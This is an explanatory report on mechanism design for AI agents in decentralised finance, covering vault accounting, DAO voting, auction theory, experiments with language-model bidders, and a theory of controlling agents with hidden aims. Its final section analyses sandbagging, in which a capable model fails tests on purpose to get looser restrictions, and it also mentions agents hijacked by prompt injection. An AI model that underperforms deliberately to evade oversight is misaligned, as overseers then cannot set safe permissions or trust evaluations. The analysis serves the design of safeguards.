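# Incentive Compatibility and Mechanism Design for AI Agents in Decentralised Finance and Governance

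## Vaults, voting delegates and the meaning of incentive compatibility

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and investing that people do through programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or a broker. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement and that, in practice, nobody can rewrite. Much of the work in DeFi is repeatedly deciding where to lend other people's money, when to move it and how to vote on the rules that govern it. On-chain agents now make some of these decisions. These agents are programs that choose blockchain transactions and either sign them or pass them on for signature, and AI models drive some of them.

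Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to do what the designer wants. With AI agents, the party that makes the decision may not be the one that collects the reward, and it may be a language model. The textbook cases leave out this difficulty.

The rules run as smart contracts. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2020) describes a smart contract as a self-executing, programmable protocol that enforces an agreement without a trusted third party. The contract can hold tokens and release them only under the conditions in its code, and everyone on the blockchain can inspect what it did. Transactions cannot be undone, so a mistake can cause a permanent loss. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary web service, where a mistaken request usually does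 little harm.

### One deposit in a vault

A vault is a smart contract that pools deposits, issues shares in the pool and invests the assets. S&P Global's *Vault Risk Assessments* treats vaults as the on-chain equivalent of managed funds. Suppose that one holds 1,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and that 800,000 shares exist, so that each share is worth 1.25 USDC. A new depositor sends in 10,000 USDC. Mancino and Pennella (2026), in *A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults*, give the standard rule for what the depositor receives:

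shares minted = deposit × total shares ÷ total assets

Here that makes 10,000 × 800,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 shares. Assets and shares grow in the same proportion, so the price per share stays at 1.25 and the newcomer takes nothing from existing holders. (An empty vault has no price yet, and the convention is to start at one share per unit deposited.)

The vault must then earn a return on its deposits. A curator selects the strategies and sets the risk limits, which cover the lending markets the vault may use, the collateral borrowers may post there, the amount that may go into each market, and the price feeds to trust. An allocator divides the deposits among the approved strategies. A keeper, which is a program running outside the blockchain, monitors conditions and submits the transactions. One firm may fill several of these roles, and an AI model could in principle fill any of them. Rebalancing,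 or moving money between strategies, may happen at fixed intervals, when some measure crosses a threshold, when a price feed changes, or when the curator decides.

Suppose the investments gain 4%. Many vaults then pay the manager a performance fee, typically 5–20% of gains above the previous peak in the share price, according to Mancino and Pennella. The contract can pay the fee by minting new shares for the manager, which dilutes everyone else. With a 10% fee, the accounts are as follows.

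| Moment | Total assets (USDC) | Total shares | Price per share | Depositor's claim (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deposit | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1.25 | none |
| After the deposit | 1,010,000 | 808,000 | 1.25 | 10,000 |
| After a 4% gain | 1,050,400 | 808,000 | 1.30 | 10,400 |
| After the fee | 1,050,400 | about 811,120 | 1.295 | 10,360 |
| After redemption | 1,040,040 | about 803,120 | 1.295 | none |

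Redemption reverses the first formula. The depositor returns 8,000 shares and receives shares × total assets ÷ total shares, or 10,360 USDC. If the vault has enough idle cash, it pays immediately. Otherwise the depositor may have to join a queue while the vault unwinds its positions.

The price per share is only as accurate as the reported value of the vault's assets, which can lag behind their actual value. Suppose the original vault has lost 100,000 USDC but still reports assets of 1 million. Holders of half the shares redeem at 1.25 USDC each, for a total of 500,000. The other 400,000 shares are now backed by 400,000 USDC, or 1.00 each, whereas an even split of the loss would have left every share worth 1.125. Holders who learn of the loss early can therefore gain by redeeming before the others.

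New vaults have a different weakness. An attacker buys the only share for one unit, then sends the vault another 10,000 units without minting shares. The next person's deposit of 10,000 is worth slightly less than one share, so a contract that rounds down issues none, and the attacker's single share has a claim on everything in the vault. Vault builders defend against this by locking some initial shares or by adding "virtual" ones to the formula that converts deposits into shares.

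Depositors carry the losses while the curator controls where the money goes, so many vaults limit the curator's powers. A timelock delays the execution of a decision, which gives depositors time to withdraw if they dislike a change. A pause role can halt the vault but cannot withdraw funds.

### One proposal in a DAO

In some systems, vaults have no specialist curator, and holders of a governance token vote to approve strategies as a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members change its funds and rules through votes that contracts carry out. Mancino and Pennella describe this form of curation as decentralised but slow and prone to voter apathy. Tarun Chitra, chief executive of the risk firm Gauntlet, says in *DeFi veteran Gauntlet raises $125 million from Japanese financial giant SBI Holdings* (Weiss, 2026) that it became clear by 2023 and 2024 that DAOs were "kind of inefficient"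 at managing many DeFi assets. Chitra has a commercial interest in this complaint because Gauntlet sells the alternative, but the complaint is common.

Suppose a DAO with 100 million voting tokens must decide whether its vault may lend in a new market. A member posts an on-chain proposal, usually after discussion on a forum, containing the exact contract calls that will run if it passes. At a set time, the contract records how many votes each account has, and later token transfers don't affect those counts for this proposal.

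Most holders have little time for such questions. A holder with 50,000 tokens can delegate the votes to someone else, keep the tokens, and reassign the votes later. The delegate may be a person or a firm, and AI delegates have already voted in DAOs through a project called Event Horizon.

Voting stays open for several days. The DAO in this example has a quorum (minimum turnout) of four million votes, counting those for and against. When voting closes, 3.1 million votes are in favour and 1.2 million against, so turnout is 4.3 million and the proposal passes. It then waits in a timelock for, say, two days, during which anyone can check the code and worried depositors can withdraw. A final transaction then executes the calls, and the vault can lend in the new market.

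### Mechanisms and truthful reports

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. The vote is a mechanism that turns ballots into a decision, with no payments. Good rules are hard to write because participants have private information, meaning facts that matter to the outcome and that only they know, such as what an asset is worth to a buyer or how risky a curator thinks a market is. They may also do things that nobody else can observe. For example, a depositor cannot tell how carefully the curator read the audit.

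A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully or acting as prescribed. The quorum rule in the example fails that test. The proposal would have failed if its opponents had not voted, but their 1.2 million votes pushed turnout past four million, so it passed.

The second-price auction is incentive compatible. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that a vault sells a position this way and that three trading firms, A, B and C, value it at 100, 80 and 50 (in thousands of dollars). Firm A bids its true 100, wins, pays 80 and gains 20. If A bid 90, it would still win and pay 80. If it bid 70, it would lose the auction and gain nothing. Firm B could win by bidding 110, but it would then pay 100 for something it values at 80. A firm's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does,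 so it gains nothing by bidding below or above its true value.

Truth-telling is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. Write U(x, o) for the gain of a participant whose true value is v, when that participant reports x and everyone else reports o. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires

U(v, o) ≥ U(r, o) for every false report r and every o.

Mamageishvili and Schlegel point out that mechanisms this robust are rare. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker condition. It requires only that truthful reporting be a participant's best strategy on average, provided that their beliefs about the other participants are correct and the others also report truthfully.

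E[U(v, o)] ≥ E[U(r, o)] for every false report r.

Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. If the rival reports truthfully, a bidder with a value of 80 who reports 80 wins 80% of the time and gains 40 with each win, for an average of 32. Reporting 60 wins 60% of the time and gains 50, for an average of 30. Reporting 100 wins every time but gains only 30. Reporting the true value therefore gives the highest average gain. But if the bidder learned that the rival had reported 10, a report of 11 would win at a price of 5.50. Whether truthful reporting is best thus depends on what bidders believe about each other and on whether reports leak.

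That payment rule also illustrates the revelation principle. In an ordinary first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, these two bidders would in equilibrium each bid half their value. The rule above does the halving for them, so they can report their true values. In general, a designer can take the equilibrium strategies of any mechanism, build them into the rules, and get the same outcome from a new mechanism that asks participants for their private information and makes honesty optimal. Designers can therefore limit their search to mechanisms of this kind. The principle assumes that participants would have found and played the equilibrium, and experiments are needed to establish whether an AI model does so.

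A mechanism must also satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that an honest participant gain at least as much by joining as by staying out. The second-price auction meets this constraint because losing bidders pay nothing. An entry fee of 25 would violate it for firm A if the firm knew it would gain only 20 before the fee.

All of this assumes an honest auctioneer. Mamageishvili and Schlegel show how a dishonest one breaks the second-price auction. After seeing A's bid of 100, the auctioneer asks B to raise its bid to 99. A then pays 99 instead of 80, and the seller's side can share the extra 19 with B. A smart contract can help prevent this. The paper describes a two-step procedure for generating random numbers. Each player first submits a hash, a digital fingerprint that commits the player to a number without disclosing it, and reveals the number only after everyone has committed.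 Bids can be committed and revealed the same way. The contract must then punish anyone who fails to reveal, or the seller could commit several false bids from different accounts and reveal only the most useful one.

### Principal, operator, model and contract

Each firm in the auction decides for itself and keeps its own gain. With an on-chain agent, these functions are split among a principal, an operator, a model and a contract. The principal is whoever the agent should serve, such as a vault depositor or a token holder. The operator deploys the agent, collects its fees and posts its bond, which is money that a contract can take after a proven fault. The model chooses an action. The contract checks the resulting transaction against its rules and either executes or rejects it.

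*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally models the last link. Its permission function takes an agent, a transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". Its incentive function takes the agent, the transaction and the states before and after it, and returns a reward or a penalty. Neither function takes the reason for the transaction as an input, and the reward goes to an account, usually one the operator controls.

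Suppose a vault's agent moves 300,000 USDC into an obscure lending market and most of it disappears. At least three quite different explanations fit these facts, and it matters a good deal which one is correct.

In one, the operator cheated by deliberately sending depositors' money to the obscure market, where it had a stake. Mancino and Pennella list such allocation to affiliated strategies among the standard conflicts between curators and depositors. DWF Labs' *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026) adds another conflict, in which the creator of an agent with a secret strategy knows the agent's trades in advance and can trade ahead of its users.

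In another case, the operator was honest but the model's aims differed from its user's. The model accepted a risk that the depositors would have refused, although nobody had told it to and nobody profited. Training might have left it disposed to chase the highest advertised yield.

The agent may instead have malfunctioned, for example by misreading a decimal point or inventing a safety record for the market. Or an outsider may have hijacked it by planting instructions in text that the model read (a prompt injection) or by stealing the signing key. In either case, the action served neither the operator nor the principal.

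A bond gives the operator a direct reason not to cheat. An operator who would make 200,000 by cheating, but has an even chance of losing a bond of 1,000,000, would lose money on average. The model does not own the bond, but a penalty might still affect its behaviour indirectly. An operator with money at stake has a reason to test, restrict or replace the model, and a model that pursues its operator's profit might take the penalty into account. How well either works is an empirical question. Against a stolen key or a misread decimal point, a bond can at most make the operator more careful beforehand and perhaps compensate depositors afterwards.

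Competing explanations for a failure can be difficult to tell apart even with full access to the code. Xia and colleagues cite a $1.78 million loss at the lending protocol Moonwell after someone misconfigured a price feed. A change to the affected component was labelled as co-authored by an AI tool, but Moonwell's post-mortem did not attribute the failure to AI-written code.

### How much AI runs in vaults in 2026

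The asset manager kpk launched "agent-powered" vaults in November 2025, with one agent to rebalance deposits and another to withdraw them from markets in trouble. Despite the label, the company's press release, carried by HackerNoon (2025), states that these agents are "not AI systems but logic-based programmes". They execute predefined actions without discretion. The company presented this as an advantage, reporting that in a liquidity squeeze during the soft launch, the software moved 20% of one vault's liquidity within seconds, while manually managed vaults took hours.

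kpk is typical of the field. Cambrian's *The Agentic Finance Landscape Report* (2026), an industry survey from February, found that the products with the most assets still relied on fixed rules to allocate capital, and that language models served mainly for interfaces, information retrieval and analysis. MPost's *Cambrian Report* (2026) summarised the finding as a continued reliance on "deterministic models" for allocation at scale. The second-quarter edition reached the same conclusion. Of the 15 yield agents that Cambrian lists there, 11 are rule-based, four are hybrids of rules and language models, and none runs on a language model alone. Among its 21 trading and portfolio assistants hybrids dominate, but the only two with the label "autonomous" are both rule-based. Cambrian sells data to agents of this kind and has no obvious motive to play down their intelligence.

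Estimates of the money involved vary enormously with the definition. DWF Labs cites an estimate that automated and agentic activity makes up 19% of all blockchain activity, which includes simple trading bots as well as AI. The same article puts users' direct deposits with agents at about $39 million, roughly half of it in ARMA, a product that Cambrian classes as rule-based. Around the start of December 2026, the data service ASPERN counted $12.86 billion in 4,108 vaults. It had observed automated execution in 360 of them, which held $4.69 billion, though their managers had declared nothing about using agents. The 1,163 vaults that were declared software-run or sat on platforms built for the purpose held $37,300 in total. *The autonomous share of capital*, an earlier ASPERN snapshot, had put that last category at $1.01 million, so the small figure is unstable. The snapshot also warned that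 an automated manager is not necessarily an AI system.

AI can also work in a vault without any authority over the money. Algithami sorts the ways an agent can connect to a blockchain into five patterns: reading data, simulating and drafting transactions, executing under delegated authority, signing autonomously, and working in groups of agents. Gauntlet, which manages risk on more than $1.5 billion, keeps its in-house agent Aria near the cautious end of this range. *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026) explains that Aria triages alerts and drafts code, while humans approve every change to production systems. Public vault records therefore offer little direct evidence of how a language model behaves when it controls the money and a contract sets the rewards. For now, most of that evidence has to come from experiments.

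## How AI agents behave under rules that reward truthful choices

The second-price auction is a convenient test for a language model because the best bid is the bidder's own value, whatever the others bid. An experimenter can assign the model a value and measure its error as the difference between that value and its bid, without having to guess the model's predictions about its rivals.

People often fail to choose truthfully even when the rules reward it. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, describes an experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which people played one of two auction formats 30 times for cash. With sealed bids, the price matched the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in at most 20% of auctions. When the price rose gradually and bidders dropped out, it matched in 76%. The two formats are equivalent in theory, because deciding when to drop out amounts to choosing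 a bid. Li also cites a test of medical students who had just gone through the American system that assigns graduates to hospitals. The test used the same algorithm, and 23% of the students submitted a false ranking, although for all practical purposes a true one served them best.

### Why a rising price is easier than a sealed bid

A rule is strategy-proof if truth-telling is a dominant strategy. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defined a stricter property to explain why people play some of these rules so much better than others. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant might first depart from the truthful plan,

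worst outcome of the truthful plan ≥ best outcome of departing.

Ordinary dominance compares the truthful plan with a departure from it, one case at a time, holding rival bids the same for both. A stricter test compares the truthful plan's worst outcome with the departure's best, so even a participant who cannot work through the cases can see which plan is safe.

Firm A from the earlier auction values a position at 100 (in thousands of dollars) and is considering a sealed bid of 120. The test fails because the worst result of bidding 100 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of bidding 120 is to win at a price near zero and gain almost 100. Yet 120 is never the better bid, which the firm must go through the cases to see. If the highest rival bid is 80, both bids win at a price of 80. If it is 110, only the bid of 120 wins, at a loss of 10. If it is 130, both lose.

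In an ascending auction, the price rises from zero and each firm either stays in or leaves for good. Suppose firm A values the item at 100. At a price of 60, it gains nothing by leaving, and if it stays and plans to leave at 100, the worst it can do is also gain nothing. At 101, leaving still gains nothing, and any purchase would be at a loss. At every price, the worst outcome of the truthful plan is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating from it, so the firm never has to think about rival bids.

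A participant can check the property without knowing how the auctioneer computes the result. Li gives the example of a 2017 American spectrum auction that paid television stations to give up their frequencies. Each station saw a series of falling offers and could quit at any time. Few stations could have checked the algorithm behind the offers, but each could see that it should stay until the offer fell below what its frequencies were worth to it. The property also prevents any group from departing from the truth in a way that benefits every member, because the first member to depart gives up an outcome at least as good as any it could gain by departing. This result does not cover members who pay each other outside the auction.

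Designers cannot always make a mechanism obviously strategy-proof. Li reports that the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof auction that gives the item to the bidder who values it most and charges only the winner. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) treats the single-item case as settled and turns to the harder case of auctions of several items.

It is also unclear how much of the clock's advantage comes from this property. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, discusses an experiment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This was still a sealed-bid auction with the same incentives, but the display removed about half of the gap in truthful bidding between sealed bids and a real ascending clock. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40% of the gap. Deciding step by step,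 which gives the clock its special property, accounted for 12%, and that part was not statistically significant. Zhang attributes the effect to the clock drawing attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids, which lead to different results in only one case. Alternatively, people may have learned from watching the outcomes.

### Sealed bids and clocks with older models

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran both formats with language models as bidders. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were drawn independently from whole-dollar amounts between $0 and $49. In the sealed version, each model submitted one bid. In the clock version, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and each model chose to stay or leave without learning whether others had left. The four models in the main test are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers picked models that still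 made enough mistakes for a change of format to matter.

| Model | Average error, sealed bid ($) | Average error, clock ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

A minus sign means that the model bid below its value. These averages can make a model's bids look more accurate than they were, because high and low bids cancel out. The average absolute difference between Claude's sealed bids and its value was about $2. Some sealed bids were off by $10 to $20, but most of these large errors disappeared in the clock auction.

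Underbidding costs the bidder little. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and faces two truthful rivals whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $50. Bidding $30 gains $3.60 on average. Bidding $25 forfeits the item in 11% of auctions and lowers the average gain to $3.33. The seller loses more if all three bidders go $5 below their values, because the same one wins but pays $5 less. A vault that sold its assets this way to underbidding agents would lose depositors' money to the buyers.

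The models wrote a short plan before each action, and the plans suggest where the errors came from. The most common plan for a sealed bid was to go slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o applied this rule of thumb whatever the payment rule. It wrote plans of this kind in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, and its bids averaged 82% to 88% of its value across the three.

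People tend to overbid in second-price auctions, but most language models tested so far in one comparison did not. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human results reconstructed from published statistics. In one second-price experiment, 67% of people's bids were above value and 6% were below. Of GPT-4o's bids that were off by more than 2%, 81% were too low. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku erred mostly by bidding too high, so a seller who expects overbidding to push up the price would be wrong about most of these models. Like people, though, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini strayed further from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. They also strayed further in sealed-bid auctions than in clock auctions, wherever there were enough bids to compare.

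### Ranking schools instead of bidding

Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof rule without payments. Students rank schools, and each student's application goes first to their top choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, and rejected students' applications go to their next choice until the rejections stop. Ranking a popular school first does not harm a student's chances elsewhere, so ranking truthfully is a dominant strategy.

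With four students and four schools, Claude put 6% of school pairs in the wrong order, Gemini 8%, GPT-4o 1% and Gemma 3%. The researchers then replaced the full ranking with a series of questions, such as whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. This version is obviously strategy-proof, but exists only for certain patterns of school priorities.

The question version produced no ranking errors, but that measure can miss wrong answers, because a student who gets a place after one answer has not ranked any pair of schools. When the researchers scored individual decisions, they found 16 errors in 194 for Claude, 3 in 210 for Gemma, and none for the other two models. These error rates are not comparable with the ranking errors, so the experiment does not establish whether the questions helped.

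Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models reported preferences truthfully much more often than people did under deferred acceptance and a variant of it. But the models were not reliably most honest under strategy-proof rules, which never reward a false ranking. For example, top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule under which students in effect exchange priorities, did not always produce more truth-telling than the deferred acceptance variant, which can reward a false ranking.

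The evidence from human participants is no clearer. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that participants often misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance and under two rules that participants can manipulate, with no significant difference in honesty among the three. Participants with higher cognitive ability misreported more often. Higher ability can lead people to strategise when they don't need to, and some prompts had a similar effect on the models.

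### How the prompt changes the choice

Someone who only operates an agent may be unable to change an auction's format but can easily change the agent's prompt. Zhu and colleagues added short texts to the prompt while keeping the rules fixed. A text explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, reduced the average miss, in either direction, from $3.20 to $1.95. Another that laid out the winning and losing cases reduced it to $1.29. Both gains fall slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompts tested. In school matching, a statement that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

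Other prompts made play worse:

- Asking a model what the other bidders would do raised the average miss from $3.16 to $3.93.
- Asking it to think one step ahead in school matching raised ranking errors from 4.2% to 7.8%.
- Asking it there what others expected it to do raised them to 9.1%.
- Telling it to be risk-averse raised the average miss in auctions to $4.71 and ranking errors in matching to about 19%.

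A cautious vault operator might well include the last of these in its instructions. It serves no purpose in this auction, because truthful bidding is already best for a risk-averse bidder who knows its value.

A prompt that makes one model's bids more accurate can make another's less accurate. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would leave an imaginary clock auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% of the average correct bid, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

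An agent's written plans are a poor guide to whether a prompt has worked. Zhu and colleagues found that when a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid close to it, but changes in what the models wrote did not track changes in how well they bid. The explanation of the payment rule improved bids, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. A different prompt, which asked models to consider the worst case, raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but had no detectable effect on bids overall.

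### Newer models and one misleading sentence

Early language models had trouble with basic economic reasoning. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions on economic decisions. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of them, did no better than guessing when it had to pick the best response to another player's move.

That weakness has largely disappeared in simple auctions. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report sealed-bid results for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard description of the rules, the average miss across the four models was 3 cents. In many of their plans, the models proved that truthful bidding is dominant, and there was almost no error left for the helpful prompts to reduce.

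Then the researchers reworded the payment rule. The new text told each bidder that its "price to win" was the highest bid from anyone else, and that it would pay this price if it bid more. This is still a second-price auction, and economists had developed this kind of description to make the benefit of honest bidding easier to see. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the standard wording, but under the new wording its bids were off by an average of $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, in which each of three bidders offers two-thirds of its value, such as $20 for a value of $30. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A buyer choosing among these models could not have predicted these changes from their results under the standard wording.

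Clock auctions are in theory easier than sealed auctions, but a capable model can also fail in them. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in private-value sealed auctions. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy but failed in every run to complete the sequence of decisions to stay or leave, so the researchers recorded no bids from it. An agent that stops answering may never buy anything.

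GPT-5-mini also did much worse when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that worth. The winner in such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated most, and so risks overpaying. Bidding one's own estimate is therefore not a dominant strategy, even in a second-price auction. On a measure based on profits, the model deviated from the theoretical benchmark by about 15% in second-price auctions and 30% in first-price ones, compared with about 18% and 48% for people. This case matters for DeFi because bidders often want a token for its resale price, which is much the same for all of them.

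The choice of model can affect how truthfully agents bid even when the right bidder wins. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two models from Meta. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, with bids from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won every auction, so monitoring only the winners would not have revealed the difference.

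This is thin evidence for a general claim about either model. Exact truthfulness is a strict standard, and the smaller model's bids were on average less than one unit too low. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in every trial, so the 30 trials look more like one test repeated than 30 different tests. Even 30 successes in 30 independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The first run made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was, because the software took the first number in each response as the bid, and that number was sometimes part of the reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the bug and ran the trials again.

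### From a proof to a working agent

A proof that a rule is strategy-proof shows that a bidder cannot raise its payoff by misreporting its value, so an operator who wants the highest payoff has no reason to order false bids, whichever model it uses. The proof does not show that the model will find the truthful bid. In these experiments, the prompts supplied both the value and the goal, and the winnings were simulated, so the results are mainly evidence about model error. They provide little evidence about models that pursue some other aim, a problem that needs its own theory, and none about models that an outsider has hijacked.

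A designer should therefore test the specific model with the wording and response format that the deployed system will use, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes. The test should include several equivalent descriptions of the rule because of the "price to win" result. It should also compare the model's bids with known values, and someone should read a sample of raw responses to check that the software recorded the bids correctly.

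Where a dominant strategy exists, the operator can also bypass the model and use one line of ordinary code to submit the value as the bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which tests small models in auctions where winners pay their own bids, points out that real bidding is rarely that simple, because an agent may also have to weigh budgets, broader goals and written notes that a calculator cannot handle. The model would then still have to estimate the item's value, which the private-value experiments stated in the prompt.

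## Mechanism theory for agents with unknown aims, hidden abilities or faults

A model may also pursue aims other than those in its instructions, and its operator may not know everything it can do. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating an AI system's reward function as private information, much as auction theory treats a bidder's value. In its cake-cutting example, two greedy agents end up with equal shares if the one that cuts must take the last piece. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) developed a fuller theory that also covers hidden abilities and agents that act as well as report.

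In this theory, an agent's preferences need not resemble human desires. If its choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe the agent as if it were maximising a score, however it works internally. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the score can depend on the prompt, so their results apply to an agent with a given set of instructions.

### Types and tests

The theory packs everything that the designer does not know about an agent into its type, t, which consists of

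- A[t], the actions it can take;
- u[t], its payoff from each action in each state of the world;
- h[t], its beliefs about that state;
- π[t], the information it will receive before it acts.

For a vault's agent, the state might be the true risk of a lending market, and A[t] might include trades that the curator does not know the agent can make.

The agent reports its type, and this report can be a test score, a transaction proposed for approval or a record built up during a trial period. Bergemann and colleagues write t ⊵ t′ when an agent of type t can pass every test that type t′ can pass. An able agent can hide its ability by failing a hard test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent cannot fake ability by passing it. Bergemann and colleagues cite some evidence of sandbagging from experiments in which models did worse on purpose after reading that a high score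 would bring restrictions. Whether a weak agent can fake ability depends on the test, since a weak model might pass if the answers were in its training data.

### Honesty and obedience together

The interaction runs in a fixed order:

1. The agent learns its type and reports some type that it can imitate.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which names an action for each piece of information that might arrive.
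3. The agent receives its information and takes any action it is able to take.
4. It receives its own payoff plus a reward, which can depend on the report, the action and the state. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibited action.

The mechanism is incentive-compatible if, for every type t,

payoff from reporting t and following the plan ≥ payoff from reporting t′ and then doing anything feasible

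for every t′ that t can imitate. Checking honesty and obedience separately would miss some problems. Suppose an agent gains nothing by feigning weakness if it then follows the plan for weak agents, and gains nothing by disobeying after an honest report. It might still gain by feigning weakness to get lighter supervision and then making a trade that the supervisors thought was beyond it.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds here, with obedience required as well as honesty. As before, the designer builds each type's equilibrium behaviour under the original rules into the new ones, this time as a recommended plan. A type that can imitate another can also send all of the other's messages, so an agent that lies and disobeys under the new rules could have done the equivalent under the original ones. It would not have gained from that deviation then, so it does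 not gain from it under the new rules. The result concerns what can happen in some equilibrium, and the agents might settle on a different one.

### Which behaviour rewards can support

Suppose a vault's agent should lend in a market when it is calm and withdraw when it is under stress. The agent can tell which state the market is in, but the contract's payments can depend only on the agent's action. The agent's own payoff from lending is 3 in both states, while its payoff from withdrawing is 1 in calm conditions and 2 under stress, so without a bonus it always lends. With a bonus of 1.5 for withdrawing, the agent still prefers to lend in calm conditions (3 against 2.5) but withdraws under stress (3.5 against 3).

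If interest rates jump under stress, lending might be worth 8 to the agent. The bonus would then have to be at least 6 to get it to withdraw, but any bonus above 2 also makes it withdraw in calm conditions, so no reward based on the action alone can make it withdraw only under stress.

Cyclical monotonicity generalises this check. Let a(s) be the prescribed action after signal s, and let U(a, s) be the agent's expected payoff from action a after that signal. For every circle of signals s₁, s₂, …, sₖ that returns to s₁, the policy must satisfy

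sum over the circle of [U(a(sⱼ), sⱼ) − U(a(sⱼ₊₁), sⱼ)] ≥ 0.

Each term is what the agent would lose by taking the action meant for the next signal. The sum is (3 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 1 in the example that works and (3 − 1) + (2 − 8) = −4 in the one that fails. Rewards cancel out because each action's reward is added once and subtracted once, so changing them cannot make a failing policy work.

The same kind of condition must hold across reports. Let Gₜ(t′) be the payoff that type t expects if it claims to be t′, receives the rewards meant for t′ and then acts as it likes. For every circle of types in which each can imitate the next,

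sum over the circle of [G(own report) − G(next type's report)] ≥ 0.

Bergemann and colleagues call the two conditions nested because G already includes the agent's best action after a lie. Rewards that depend on the report and the action, but not on the state, can support a policy if and only if every type passes the check on signals and the designer can choose rewards that also pass the check on reports.

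If able agents can imitate weak ones but not the reverse, imitation between them cannot form a cycle. The designer can therefore always get an able agent to reveal its ability by paying it a large enough bonus. A designer who can only allow or forbid actions cannot pay a bonus, so the outcome depends on how ability and aims are related.

### Setting permissions from test results

Let θ be the right share of a vault's deposits to put into a risky market, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent learns θ, which is never available to the contract. An agent with bias b wants to place θ + b, and an agent with ability c can place at most c. The contract caps the share at m, so the agent places the smallest of θ + b, c and m. The depositors' loss is the squared distance between the share placed and θ.

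For an agent with a known bias and a cap between b and c, the expected loss works out as

m × b² + (1 − m)³ ÷ 3 − 2b³ ÷ 3.

Raising the cap lets the agent respond when θ is high but also gives it more room to overshoot. The loss is smallest at m = 1 − b, or at the agent's ability if that is lower.

Now suppose the agent is equally likely to have ability 0.8 or ability 1, and that a test can tell the two types apart if the stronger one tries.

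| | Best cap for the weaker agent | Best cap for the stronger agent | Best caps that the designer can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent less biased (0.1 against 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Stronger agent more biased (0.3 against 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.776 for both |

When the stronger agent is less biased, the test lets the designer do as well as if it had known both ability and bias from the start. Passing the test earns a looser cap, which the stronger agent wants, and the weaker agent cannot pass.

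When the stronger agent is more biased, the designer would like to give it the tighter cap, but the agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the weaker agent's looser cap of 0.8. The designer's best option is a single cap of 1 − √((0.1² + 0.3²) ÷ 2), or about 0.776, for both types, so the test doesn't help. The common cap still reduces the expected loss from 0.041 to 0.033, compared with 0.032 if the designer could see the agent's type.

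Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a continuous range of abilities when rules only cap the action from above. If bias rises with ability and then falls, the best rule sets a single cap for a middle group and loosens it for agents that prove to be very able. In every version, the designer must already know how bias varies with ability. That is a lot to assume about current models, and testing ability alone cannot show how bias varies with it.

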